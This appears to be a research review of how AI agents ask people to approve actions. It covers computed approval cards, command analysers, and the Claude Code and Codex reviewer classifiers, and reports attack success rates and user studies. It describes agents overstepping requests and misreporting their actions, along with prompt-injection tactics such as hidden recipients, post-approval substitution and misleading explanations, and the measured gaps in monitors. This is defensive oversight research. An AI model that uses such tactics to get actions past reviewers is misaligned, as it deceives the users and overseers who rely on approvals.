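| System and test | Flagged among commands that should need approval | Flagged among ordinary or read-only commands |
|---|---|---|
| Weng's prototype, GTFOBins and tldr-pages | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| CARE, default setting | 75.9% | 1.8% |
| CARE, lower threshold | 96.8% | 23.1% |
| CARE, unfamiliar GTFOBins programs | 59.4% | 15.9% |
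| ShellPlan, Li's main test | 100% | 7.5% |

The commands differ from row to row, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Li included Weng's prototype in their comparisons.

Part of Weng's claim is certainly right. An analyser given only the text `npm test` has to return the same answer for every project, so however good its rules are, it either misses harmful scripts or raises false alarms about harmless ones. All three systems already use some information beyond the text: Weng's prototype reads scripts, CARE checks where file paths lead, and ShellPlan examines a project's Git settings.

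But most of the uninspectable labels in Weng's test arose simply because nobody had written an entry for the program. Text-only analysis can't remove the trade-off altogether, but these results don't show that it has to be nearly as bad as 10.0% and 87.0%. Avoiding it for commands like `npm test` takes more information or tighter restrictions. Weng suggests analysing programs inside their interpreters or through their requests to the operating system, and recording more precisely where files came from.

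### What the approval covers

An accurate card is of little use if a different command runs after approval. Weng's mediator computes a hash of the approved command, a short code that changes if the command does, and refuses to run any command with a different hash. It stopped all three substitutions in Weng's tests. This shows that the check works, but an agent might still find a way around the mediator.

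A hash also can't detect a change in the command's surroundings. The rsync command has the same hash whether it deletes 412 photographs or 413. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, a working draft from September, found a similar gap in Claude Code. In Wang's test project, the user approved a `git commit` command, and the agent later ran exactly that command. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit also included an edit that the user had not meant to include, because the project's settings triggered a further step. Wang then tied each approval to the user, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. This stopped one agent from using another's approval, but it made a difference in only one of the 20 `git commit` runs. The extra effect came from a process that the command started, which changed none of the recorded details.

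*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* proposes a remedy called EffectGuard, which makes a trial run of a risky action and asks the user to approve the result. The approval covers only that result, so an extra photograph on the deletion list would require a new one. The method depends on an accurate trial run, so it would struggle with the script on web01 and with the code that `make deploy` downloads.

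*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) extends Consent Integrity from the shell to an agent that operates a web browser. The system computes the card from the pending web action and checks that nothing else runs. Unlike Weng's prototype, it is part of a working agent, and it comes with a benchmark of 24 scenarios, including both attacks and legitimate tasks.

Weng leaves open whether people understand an accurate card once they see it, since measuring that would take a study with human participants.

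## Approval cards written by the agent and cards computed from the call

Weng starts from a demonstration that injected content can change the descriptions that released agents display. The vendors placed this problem outside their threat models (the attacks their products are meant to withstand).

An attacker's false description is harder to deal with than a model's mistake. A model that sometimes overlooks `--delete` also sometimes mentions it, so its descriptions carry some information about the command. An attacker can give every harmful command the sentence that a harmless one would have. What an approver learns from a sentence depends on a ratio:

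odds of harm after reading = odds before × (chance of the sentence if harmful / chance if harmless)

If the sentence is equally likely in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the approver learns nothing. Making the model better at explaining code wouldn't change that.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, measured how much an approver gains from a card that trusted code computes from the call. They designed and built a system called Agent Step-Up and also designed its tests, in which they attacked it with scripts and had 15 language models act as approvers.

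### From a tool call to a card

The system's central part is a gateway, a program on a different machine from the agent. The gateway holds the credentials for carrying out actions such as sending email, so the agent has to go through it. A call that needs approval takes these steps:

1. The agent sends the gateway a tool call and, if it likes, an explanation in its own words.
2. The gateway rewrites the call as a record in a fixed format and computes the record's hash.
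3. A policy decides whether to allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.
4. If the policy requires approval, the gateway stores the record and gives the agent only an identifier for the request.
5. The user opens the gateway's approval page on a phone and sees a card computed from the record. To approve, the user unlocks a passkey, a secret key on the phone, which signs a message that includes the hash.
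6. When the agent returns with the identifier, the gateway runs the stored record, once.

Suppose a user asks the agent to email a weekly report to their boss, and the agent adds a blind copy to a stranger. The record would look roughly like this:

```
tool:     send_email
class:    send
to:       "boss@example.test"        (recipient)
bcc:      "collector@example.test"   (recipient)
subject:  "Weekly report"            (text)
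targets:  boss@example.test, collector@example.test
```

The full record also lists the user, session, agent and expiry time, but not the agent's explanation. The class is one of eight: read, write, delete, send, pay, execute, network or administration.

The gateway puts values into a standard form before computing the hash. For example, it makes file paths absolute and stores a shell command as a list of separate arguments. It rejects any argument that the tool's schema doesn't list. It also allows only one amount of money per call, so an agent can't add a negative amount to make the total look small.

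The gateway runs its own copy of the call, so the agent gains nothing by changing the call after approval. If the agent resubmits different arguments, the gateway reports a mismatch and runs nothing. In scripted tests, attackers who changed the arguments after approval always succeeded when the approval covered only the session, and never did against the gateway.

Many of the software kits developers use to build agents don't ensure that the approved call is the one that runs. Kodathala and colleagues could test eight approval mechanisms for this protection. Three kept the approved call fixed, one did so partly, and four let another party change what would run. The kits also generally leave the wording of the approval card to the developer. The researchers did not run these tests on Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor.

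### Six rules for the layout

Computing the card from the record isn't enough, because the agent still chooses many of the values in it. Six rules limit what an agent can do with those values:

| Rule | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Show each value's type, and put text in quotation marks | A yes-or-no setting of `true` that looks the same as the word "true" |
| Make unusual characters visible, replace runs of blanks with a count, and shorten long values with a warning and a way to expand them | Text that the approver can't see or would have to scroll to find |
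| List argument names in their own section, each with the prefix `arg.` | An argument named "Target" that looks like one of the card's own labels |
| Treat every recipient, account, web address and path as a target, and list all of them in the title | A second recipient in a field that the approver doesn't check |
| Flag any command that passes code to an interpreter, such as `bash -c` or `python -c` | A program that looks like an ordinary argument |
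| Collapse the agent's explanation by default and label it untrusted | An approver who takes the explanation for the gateway's own account |

The card for the email lists both addresses in its title and shows two recipients in a risk note. The agent's sentence about sending the report to the boss can still appear at the bottom, in the untrusted box.

The rules help less with the rsync command. The card would show `--delete` among the arguments, but none of the six rules would require it to explain that the option removes files. Weng's mediator is meant to work out what a command does, while this gateway mainly reports what the call contains. The contents of an email or payment call show most of its effect, but a shell command still has to be interpreted, so this kind of gateway would need an analyser or a manual lookup to help an approver who doesn't know rsync.

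### Why two actions must never share a card

An approver can base a decision only on what the card shows. If a wanted payment and a fraudulent one produce the same card, even a careful approver has to accept both or refuse both, and so gets one wrong. Kodathala and colleagues therefore require the card to be injective, meaning that different records always produce different cards.

They found a failure of this kind in MCP's elicitation feature, which lets a server ask the user a question. The standard Python SDK passes on whatever message the server writes. In their test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced byte-for-byte identical requests, and both payments went through after the user accepted. The MCP specification directs sensitive interactions to a different mode, so the result applies only to form prompts and clients that rely on them.

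A sample card in Google's Agent Payments Protocol has a subtler version of the problem. The user's signature covers the payee's unique identifier, but the card shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses. If two payees had the same name, the approver couldn't tell from the card which one the signature was valid for.

Kodathala and colleagues check their cards with an automated test that looks for different records with the same card. The test provides good evidence, but not proof, that different records get different cards. Approvers can also miss a difference between two cards. The gateway prints the record's hash on the card, for example, but few people would notice if the hash changed. The quotation marks, type labels and full list of targets matter because they put the difference where an approver is likely to look.

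The requirement covers only differences between records, so when the Makefile changes, the card for `make deploy` stays the same unless the gateway adds the file's contents to the record.

### Fifteen language models as approvers

For their main test, Kodathala and colleagues chose recent models from nine vendors, usually a leading model and a cheaper one from each. They gave each model the user's original request and one action to approve or refuse, and told it to approve only what the user had asked for.

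In some of the 23 harmful actions, the agent named the right payee but paid someone else, or added a hidden recipient. Others used blank characters, misleading labels, look-alike web addresses or claims of urgency. The 11 harmless actions, such as a large payment that the user had requested, only looked suspicious.

Each model judged every action in three forms: the agent's description alone, the computed card with the agent's explanation, and the computed card without it. It judged each form four times, once at a setting that makes answers nearly repeatable and three times with more randomness. That gives 15 × 34 × 3 × 4 = 6,120 decisions.

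The next table shows the overall result and six of the models. The card here includes the agent's explanation.

| Approver | Harmful refused, agent's text | Harmful refused, card | Harmless refused, agent's text | Harmless refused, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30% | 100% | 0% | 9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 40% | 100% | 0% | 36% |
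| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 37% | 100% | 0% | 39% |
| Grok 4.7 | 39% | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| All 15 models | 30% | 98% | 0% | 16% |

Every model refused more of the harmful actions when it saw the card computed from the call than when it saw the agent's description. In the repeatable run, all 15 models approved the email with the blind copy when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card. One model said it approved the email because the action matched the request exactly, which was a reasonable conclusion from the description.

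The models caught all of the hidden recipients, false accounts of what the agent was doing and commands hidden behind blanks when they had the card, but none of them when they had only the agent's text. They caught 96% of look-alike web addresses from the agent's text alone, because it repeated the suspicious address. With the card, they did worst when the agent had substituted a plausible value in plain sight, such as an account number with two digits swapped, and refused 88% of those actions.

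The comparison favours the card because the agent's text was shown without the call, whereas Claude Code and Codex normally show the command along with any description. The researchers didn't test the unformatted call on its own, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the six rules and the risk notes and how much from seeing the call at all. The raw call might have been enough to reveal something as plain as an extra recipient.

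The refusals of harmless actions were partly caused by the test's design. To avoid using real documents, the researchers filled message bodies with strings such as `<report placeholder>`. The card displayed the string but the agent's description did not, so some models refused on the grounds that the email contained a placeholder instead of the report. Of the 103 refusals of harmless cards, 88 gave this reason. Without them, the refusal rate would be about 2%. The placeholders can't account for the gain on harmful actions, since only 81 of the 1,348 refusals of harmful actions mentioned one. Even if all 81 had been approvals, the models would still have refused 92% of harmful actions.

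The difference between 16% and 2% would matter a great deal in practice. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, models shown the card would refuse 98 of them. They would also refuse 1,584 harmless requests at the 16% rate, or 198 at the 2% rate. Ordinary harmless requests should be refused less often than either rate suggests, since the 11 harmless actions were chosen to look suspicious. But a card that shows more also gives an approver more to object to, and 11 invented examples are too few to estimate how often that would lead to a harmless request being refused.

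Removing the agent's explanation from the card made almost no difference to these models, changing at most two of a model's 34 decisions in the repeatable run. The models evidently based their decisions on the computed fields when the card included them.

### An approver who believes the agent

Other approvers might give the agent's words more weight. Kodathala and colleagues explored this with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking, travel bookings and workplace chat while attackers plant instructions in what they read. The researchers replayed the benchmark's recorded correct calls for each user's task, without running an agent, and inserted the calls that an attacker wanted. In each of the 609 combinations of a task and an attack, the request for the attacker's action came with a claim that the agent was carrying out the user's next step.

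Two simple programs stood in for the approver. One compared what it was shown with the action the user's task called for. The other treated the agent's text as true whenever it was shown. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Tasks | Comparing approver, agent's text | Comparing approver, card | Believing approver, card with agent's text | Believing approver, card alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
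| Email and calendar | 46% | 0% | 46% | 2% |
| Travel | 30% | 0% | 30% | 5% |
| Banking | 67% | 0% | 67% | 1% |
| Workplace chat | 80% | 19% | 80% | 20% |
| All 609 pairs | 54% | 3% | 54% | 5% |

For the comparing approver, the card cut successful attacks from 54% to 3%. The remaining successes were actions that the policy allowed without asking, such as fetching a web page, so no card appeared. The 609 pairs come from only 26 different attacks, so the 95% intervals are wide, at 42% to 65% with the agent's text and 0% to 11% with the card.

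The comparing approver is also better than any person could be, because it checks the whole card against the card that the correct action would have produced, which a person doesn't have. Its 3% is best read as what a perfect reader could achieve using the card.

The believing approver got no benefit from the card while the agent's text remained on it, because it ignored the correct recipient and amount on the screen. When the researchers removed the text, successful attacks fell from 54% to 5%. This result follows largely from how they programmed the approver, but it does show a weakness of mixed cards, which is that the label "untrusted" doesn't protect an approver who ignores it.

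A designer could respond by removing the agent's explanation, but the approver would then lose the stated purpose of the action, which the call often doesn't contain. Results from the 15 models suggest that the explanation does little harm to a reader who checks the computed fields first. Whether to remove it for human approvers depends on how many of them would check those fields first.

Showing too little of the call can also let attacks through. Some payment systems display only the payee and the amount. Kodathala and colleagues tested this kind of display using an agent that described its actions honestly and a third simulated approver, which reads the main fields but misses some differences. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time with the short display and 6% with the full card, because the short one left out details such as an email's subject, body or extra recipients.

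In every AgentDojo comparison, displaying the card on a phone had no measurable benefit over having trusted code display it on the agent's own computer. This was inevitable because the simulated attacker controlled the agent but never the computer's screen. A separate device should help when an attacker also controls the screen.

Even with the full card, repeated requests remained a problem because each one gave the approver another chance to miss something. An agent that made up to 30 different harmful requests in one session got at least one past the third simulated approver in 45% to 60% of trials, despite limits on how often it could ask. The exact figures depend on assumed miss rates, such as a 20% chance of overlooking a change in the first part of an email address.

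### What the proof assumes

Kodathala and colleagues also analysed the design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols and can prove that none exists within a model of the system. In their model, the attacker controls the agent completely and can open any number of sessions. The main guarantee is:

if action A runs under approval n, then the approver had earlier approved A under n

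The Tamarin proof assumes that the approver decides from the card's trusted fields, that only the user can register the first passkey, and that the approval page shows the card that matches the hash it asks the phone to sign. The phone doesn't display what it signs, so the user has to trust the page to show the right card.

The researchers then dropped each assumption in turn, and the guarantee failed every time. Without the assumption about trusted fields, Tamarin found a sequence in which the agent requests a payment of 500 to an attacker but explains it as sending 5 to Alice. The approver reads the explanation and accepts, and the phone signs the hash of the real payment. The gateway then pays the attacker 500, although the approver agreed only to send 5 to Alice.

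The system still gave a weaker guarantee, that A runs only if the user's phone has signed its hash. Every component had worked correctly, yet the gateway would hold a valid signature for a payment the user didn't mean to make. In a dispute, the signature would prove which action the phone signed but not what the user believed they were approving. Kodathala and colleagues therefore distinguish the two claims.

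The proof therefore depends on the assumption that the reader decides from the trusted fields. The 15 models mostly did so, and the believing approver was designed not to. No people took part in any of these tests, so the tests can't show how often a person would.

### What Claude Code's reviewer reads

In auto mode, Claude Code avoids the problem by withholding the agent's prose from the classifier that reviews actions. Since version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in that mode on every plan, so in many sessions nobody reads the description before the command runs.

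According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from 2026, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes Claude's own messages, tool output and the descriptions attached to tool calls. For the website command, the classifier would receive the user's request and `rsync -a --delete build/ web01:/srv/site/`, but not the description "Copy the built site to the server".

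Anthropic removes the agent's prose because it could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removes tool output because injected content usually enters through web pages and files. When the company tried including both, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Given only the tool calls, the classifier let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The post doesn't give figures for these comparisons.

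Withholding all this deprives the classifier of useful context. If the user never mentioned a job called abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. It would also lack context for `make deploy` if Claude had only read the Makefile earlier in the session, because the file's contents would be tool output, which the classifier doesn't receive. If Claude wrote the Makefile, the classifier receives the commands in an earlier tool call, and Anthropic instructs it to judge what such a file would do when it runs.

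The classifier makes mistakes even when its information is accurate. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. It let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond the user's wishes, and 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise overwriting a project's shared history. A better description of the command wouldn't have prevented these errors. The tests used a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5.

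Anthropic has since added facts that the harness gathers itself. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs `git status` and gives the classifier the result. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests in which Apollo Research, an AI safety research company, inserted invented attacks into real sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context of this kind, including whether a repository is public. The share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. As with `make deploy`, some of what an approver needs is in neither the call nor the agent's description, so the harness has to look it up.

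Under one of its default rules, the classifier blocks `rm -rf "$VAR"` if the conversation doesn't show what `VAR` contains. The agent can try again with the actual path written out. This is a practical way to handle some uninspectable commands, because it makes the agent produce one that a reviewer can read.

The classifier does read the agent's prose when Claude hands part of a task to a subagent. Claude's instructions take the place of the user's messages in the subagent's session, so the subagent's actions could look authorised when the user never asked for them. The classifier therefore checks the instructions before the subagent starts. It also reviews the subagent's final report. In both cases, it judges the text itself rather than using it as evidence about some other action.

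The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, an instruction file that often belongs to the project. Anthropic ignores auto-mode settings in a project's own settings files because someone could use them to slip in permissive rules, but it lets CLAUDE.md influence the classifier. An untrusted project might therefore affect both the agent and the classifier that reviews it.

Anthropic's current documentation confirms that the classifier receives user messages, CLAUDE.md and tool calls other than simple lookups, but not tool results. This description covers only requests that Claude Code itself sends. In a growing number of sessions, Anthropic's servers run the review instead, and the documentation doesn't list what the reviewer reads there.

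### What Codex's reviewer reads

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a different design for Codex, in which the reviewer typically sees the user's messages, the updates the agent has shown the user, relevant tool calls with their output, and the exact action awaiting approval. It doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, but it rarely does.

The agent's justification for a command seems to reach the reviewer too. Cunningham's change kept it out of the raw context for a retry but left it in the structured record of the action. Codex relies partly on a warning to the reviewer. A test in *Add guardian follow-up reminder* includes instructions to treat the transcript, the arguments and the planned action as untrusted evidence.

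| Approver | User's request | Agent's prose | Tool call | Earlier tool output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kodathala and colleagues, agent's text | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kodathala and colleagues, computed card | Yes | In a labelled box, or removed | Yes | No |
| Claude Code's classifier, in the engineering post | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Codex's reviewer | Yes | Yes, except hidden reasoning | Yes | Relevant parts |

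*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that Codex's reviewer refused 90.3% of invented actions that went beyond the user's wishes and 99.3% of invented attacks through injected content. It approved 99.1% of real requests from OpenAI's staff. Testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. The 90.3% can't be compared with Anthropic's results, because Anthropic's 52 cases of the same kind were real.

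A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs put both products through the same 72 scenarios with injected content, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's recent models without a reviewer, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex's reviewer reduced the share of successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%. The test doesn't show whether either reviewer would do better or worse if it read different material.

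Two experiments seem to disagree on that question. Anthropic's classifier did worse when it was also given the agent's messages and tool output, while Kodathala and colleagues' 15 models did equally well with and without the agent's explanation. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. The 15 models compared a short request with one clearly laid-out action, and the agent's text was a few lines in a labelled box. Anthropic's classifier had to read long sessions and decide whether a vague request covered a drastic step. In that task, an agent that described the command correctly could still easily mislead a reviewer about what the user meant. Anthropic also added the messages and tool output together, so the tool output or the extra length may have caused some of the decline.

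## What human reviewers approve under different displays

The language models that Kodathala and colleagues tested based their decisions mostly on a card's computed fields. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or refuse an agent's requests to find out how people respond to different approval prompts. Some requests looked harmless even when the prompt described the call exactly.

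### An exact request that hides the problem

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". Injected content in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

The description "Send report.csv to the auditor" matches this call exactly, and a card computed from the call would show the same file and recipient. The user has approved the auditor, and the agent is allowed to send email. But neither the description nor the card shows that the auditor will receive the raw rows, which the user had ruled out. Opening the file would reveal them, but an approver has little reason to open a file with such an ordinary name.

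Hossain and colleagues describe a violation as cumulative when an approver can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. In a local violation, such as sending a file to someone the user has excluded, the call itself contains the evidence.

### Four displays

Each participant used one of four displays, with 20 people per display. After two practice rounds, they judged 12 requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing. Six requests were harmless and six broke the user's restrictions.

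| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with the call's exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

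Approvals of harmless requests matter because a display could eliminate unsafe approvals by making people refuse everything. That didn't happen here: between the first display and the last, unsafe approvals fell by 37 out of 120, while approvals of harmless requests fell by only seven out of 120.

The trade-off would be worse in ordinary use, where few requests are unsafe. If only one request in a hundred broke a restriction and reviewers behaved as they did in the study, they would refuse about 19 more harmless requests for each additional unsafe one they stopped by switching from the first display to the last. They might also pay less attention. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare.

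The better decisions also took more effort. The log more than doubled the median decision time, and scores on a standard workload scale rose from 27.3 with the short description to 44.3 with the log and 43.0 with the consequence display.

Comprehension rose as unsafe approvals fell, but the experiment doesn't establish that one caused the other. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) found that understanding made almost no difference to consent. Among people who were free to agree regardless of their quiz score, 96.9% of those who had understood the terms agreed, as did 97.3% of those who hadn't. People reading a privacy policy may have little reason to refuse, whereas Hossain and colleagues' participants had to decide which requests to stop.

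### How certain the differences are

The last two displays contain the same facts, so they give the cleanest comparison. Unsafe approvals fell from 39 to 29 out of 120. After adjusting for differences among participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The consequence display may therefore help a great deal, make no difference or do slight harm.

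The intervals for comprehension and for approvals of harmless requests are also consistent with no effect. People decided about five seconds faster with the consequence display than with the log. This result is a little firmer because its interval, from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds, just excludes zero.

These intervals are wide because only 20 people made the 240 decisions for each display, so a few unusually careless participants could shift the result. Judging by the width of the interval for unsafe approvals, a study would need roughly 90 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of eight points.

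The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, who may be more or less careful than people who approve an agent's actions at work. The researchers didn't publish an analysis plan before collecting data, and they describe the results as exploratory. The 22.5-point gap between the short description and the full log is harder to attribute to chance, although it also comes from 20 people per display.

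### What the first two displays reveal about fidelity

When the display changed from the short description to the exact arguments, unsafe approvals fell from 66 to 52 out of 120. This comparison is the most relevant to the fidelity of descriptions, because the arguments can show a recipient or file that a description left out or got wrong. Hossain and colleagues give no interval for the reduction. A simple calculation that treats every decision as independent gives an interval of −1 to 24 percentage points, but the true interval is probably wider because each person made several decisions.

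Even if the reduction is real, better fidelity may not be the cause. Hossain and colleagues don't say who wrote the short descriptions or whether any were false. If all of them were true but brief, people benefited from extra detail rather than from having an error corrected. The second display also added the arguments to the description instead of replacing it, so the result doesn't show whether people relied on the description or the arguments.

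Neither display included the user's restriction. A participant who didn't know that the auditor should receive only totals couldn't have judged the invoice request correctly, however good the description. Two thirds of the unsafe requests were cumulative violations, which exact arguments can't reveal. The arguments may have helped a lot with the other third, or they may just have made people more cautious. The paper separates the two kinds of violation only for the log and the consequence display, so readers can't tell which.

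The requests also differed from shell commands, whose arguments are harder to interpret than an email address.

A direct test would show people faithful or unfaithful descriptions of the same calls, with the call itself either visible or hidden. No published experiment appears to have done this with human approvers.

### How a file's history supplies the missing fact

The consequence display depends on a monitor that records each tool call and its effects, without using the agent's account. For every file, the monitor keeps a history of the material it came from. When the agent writes a new file, that file inherits the histories of everything that went into it:

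history(new file) ⊇ history(input 1) ∪ history(input 2) ∪ …

The symbol ⊇ means "includes at least", and ∪ combines the histories. If the agent creates `report.csv` from an invoice file and a template, the report's history includes both, even if the agent copied only the column headings from the invoice file. This rule overstates what the report contains so that a sensitive source doesn't drop out of the history. Weng's mediator also tracks where files came from, but mainly to recognise downloaded code.

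The monitor can't judge the invoice case from the history alone, because a legitimate file of totals also comes from the raw invoices. It also has to check how the agent made the file. Here the log records that the agent selected raw rows instead of adding them up.

The approval card quotes the user's restriction. Just above the buttons, it shows the statement "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and a note that the action would send the file to the auditor. The approver can open the two events that support this statement. The full log contains the same facts, but an approver using it has to find the relevant events and connect them.

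The card doesn't show whether the action breaks the restriction, so the approver has to decide. That omission may be wise. In an experiment described in Help Net Security's *AI vs. you*, people who read a model's reasoning about a permission request often moved toward the model's judgment, and some supported an unsafe decision as a result.

One sentence may be too short to describe a long chain of events. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with the consequence display, the same number as with the log.

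### When the record is incomplete

For each action, the monitor returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. "Unknown" means the record is too incomplete to decide, so it resembles the uninspectable label. In a test on 120 scripted violations, the monitor detected 107, returned "unknown" for six and missed seven, which would be silent passes. It also raised false alarms about five of 120 harmless actions.

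When the researchers gave the monitor only part of the record, the share of cumulative violations it detected fell from 86.2% to 63.8%. They also tested software that blocked every violation and every unknown case without asking a person. For an agent running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, blocking the unknown cases preserved most of the protection but also stopped some legitimate work. With the incomplete record, the number of unsafe actions that ran rose from six to eight out of 120, and the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 83.3% to 76.7%.

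This works only if the monitor can detect that something is missing. If the agent copied the invoice rows with a program that the monitor didn't observe, `report.csv` might seem unrelated to the invoices, and the card would then omit the most important fact, that the file contains invoice data. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person, along with a note of what evidence is missing, but they haven't tested how people would respond.

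### When the display is wrong

All the consequence statements in the four-display study were correct, so Hossain and colleagues call for another study that shows people wrong or incomplete statements and measures how many they catch.

The closest evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which studied people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. In the first study, a participant ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two items.

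For a later experiment, the researchers designed a display that lists the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a green check mark beside each requirement the agent has met. Clicking an item shows the supporting evidence. They built the lists from the agent's own log, so a requirement that the log wrongly recorded as met also got a check mark.

Twelve employees of a large technology company used this display and the ordinary log to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. The counts below follow from the paper's published percentages and averages.

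| Result | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new display, people rejected wrong answers faster but didn't reject more of them, and they were more confident about the ones they missed. With so few participants, the difference in speed could easily be due to chance, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero. The participants were judging finished answers rather than deciding whether to let an action go ahead.

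Hossain and colleagues found the opposite, with participants' confidence matching their accuracy slightly better with the consequence display than with the log. The results may differ because one study's display contained only true statements, while the other's could repeat the agent's errors. If so, a clear layout makes people more confident in the content whether or not it is correct, which helps only when it is correct.

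Links to evidence offer some protection, but people have to open them and interpret what they find. In an earlier comparison by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced programmers sometimes treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but none produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and some misread the evidence they had.

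### Accurate descriptions that people still approve

People also approve actions that go beyond their request when the description is accurate and easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Seven of the day's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

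The 34 participants who had to approve every action spent an average of about eight seconds on each. They approved 40.3% of the requests that went beyond the task. Participants may have welcomed some of these actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 approved. Excluding that call, they approved 32.4%. Twelve let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages. The prompts described these effects openly, so a more faithful description would probably not have changed many decisions.

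The other two groups saw the same descriptions but made different decisions. In one group, a model handled routine actions and asked people only about the rest, and they approved 46.1% of the requests that went beyond the task. The other group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and most chose to have the agent ask each time. When it asked, the group approved 66.8% of such requests.

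The last figure covers only prompts that a participant's own rules had produced, and Yan recruited some of that group later, so the cause of the difference is unclear. But the 26.5-point gap between 40.3% and 66.8% is larger than the gap between any two neighbouring displays in Hossain and colleagues' study. How and when a system asks for approval may matter as much as what the prompt contains.

### What developers say they read

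Experiments encourage people to concentrate on each prompt, and developers describe more varied habits in their everyday work. In Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 107 software practitioners answered questions about permission requests, and could choose more than one answer:

| How they handle requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
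| Check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

In the full sample of 115, 62.6% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. One developer interviewed had approved an action, and the agent then did something the developer didn't expect. About three quarters of those surveyed said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, but this should help only when the prompt makes it obvious that the action would do one of these things.

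Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review the actions they approve as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this (70%) than those who weren't (43%). The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could matter because heavier users may hear about more problems and face more prompts.

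Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what an agent changed in the code, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without scrutiny. These are self-reports, so they can't establish that reading diffs makes anyone more careful. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check before they approve. A shell command has no equivalent unless the harness produces one, for example by listing the files that a trial run would delete.
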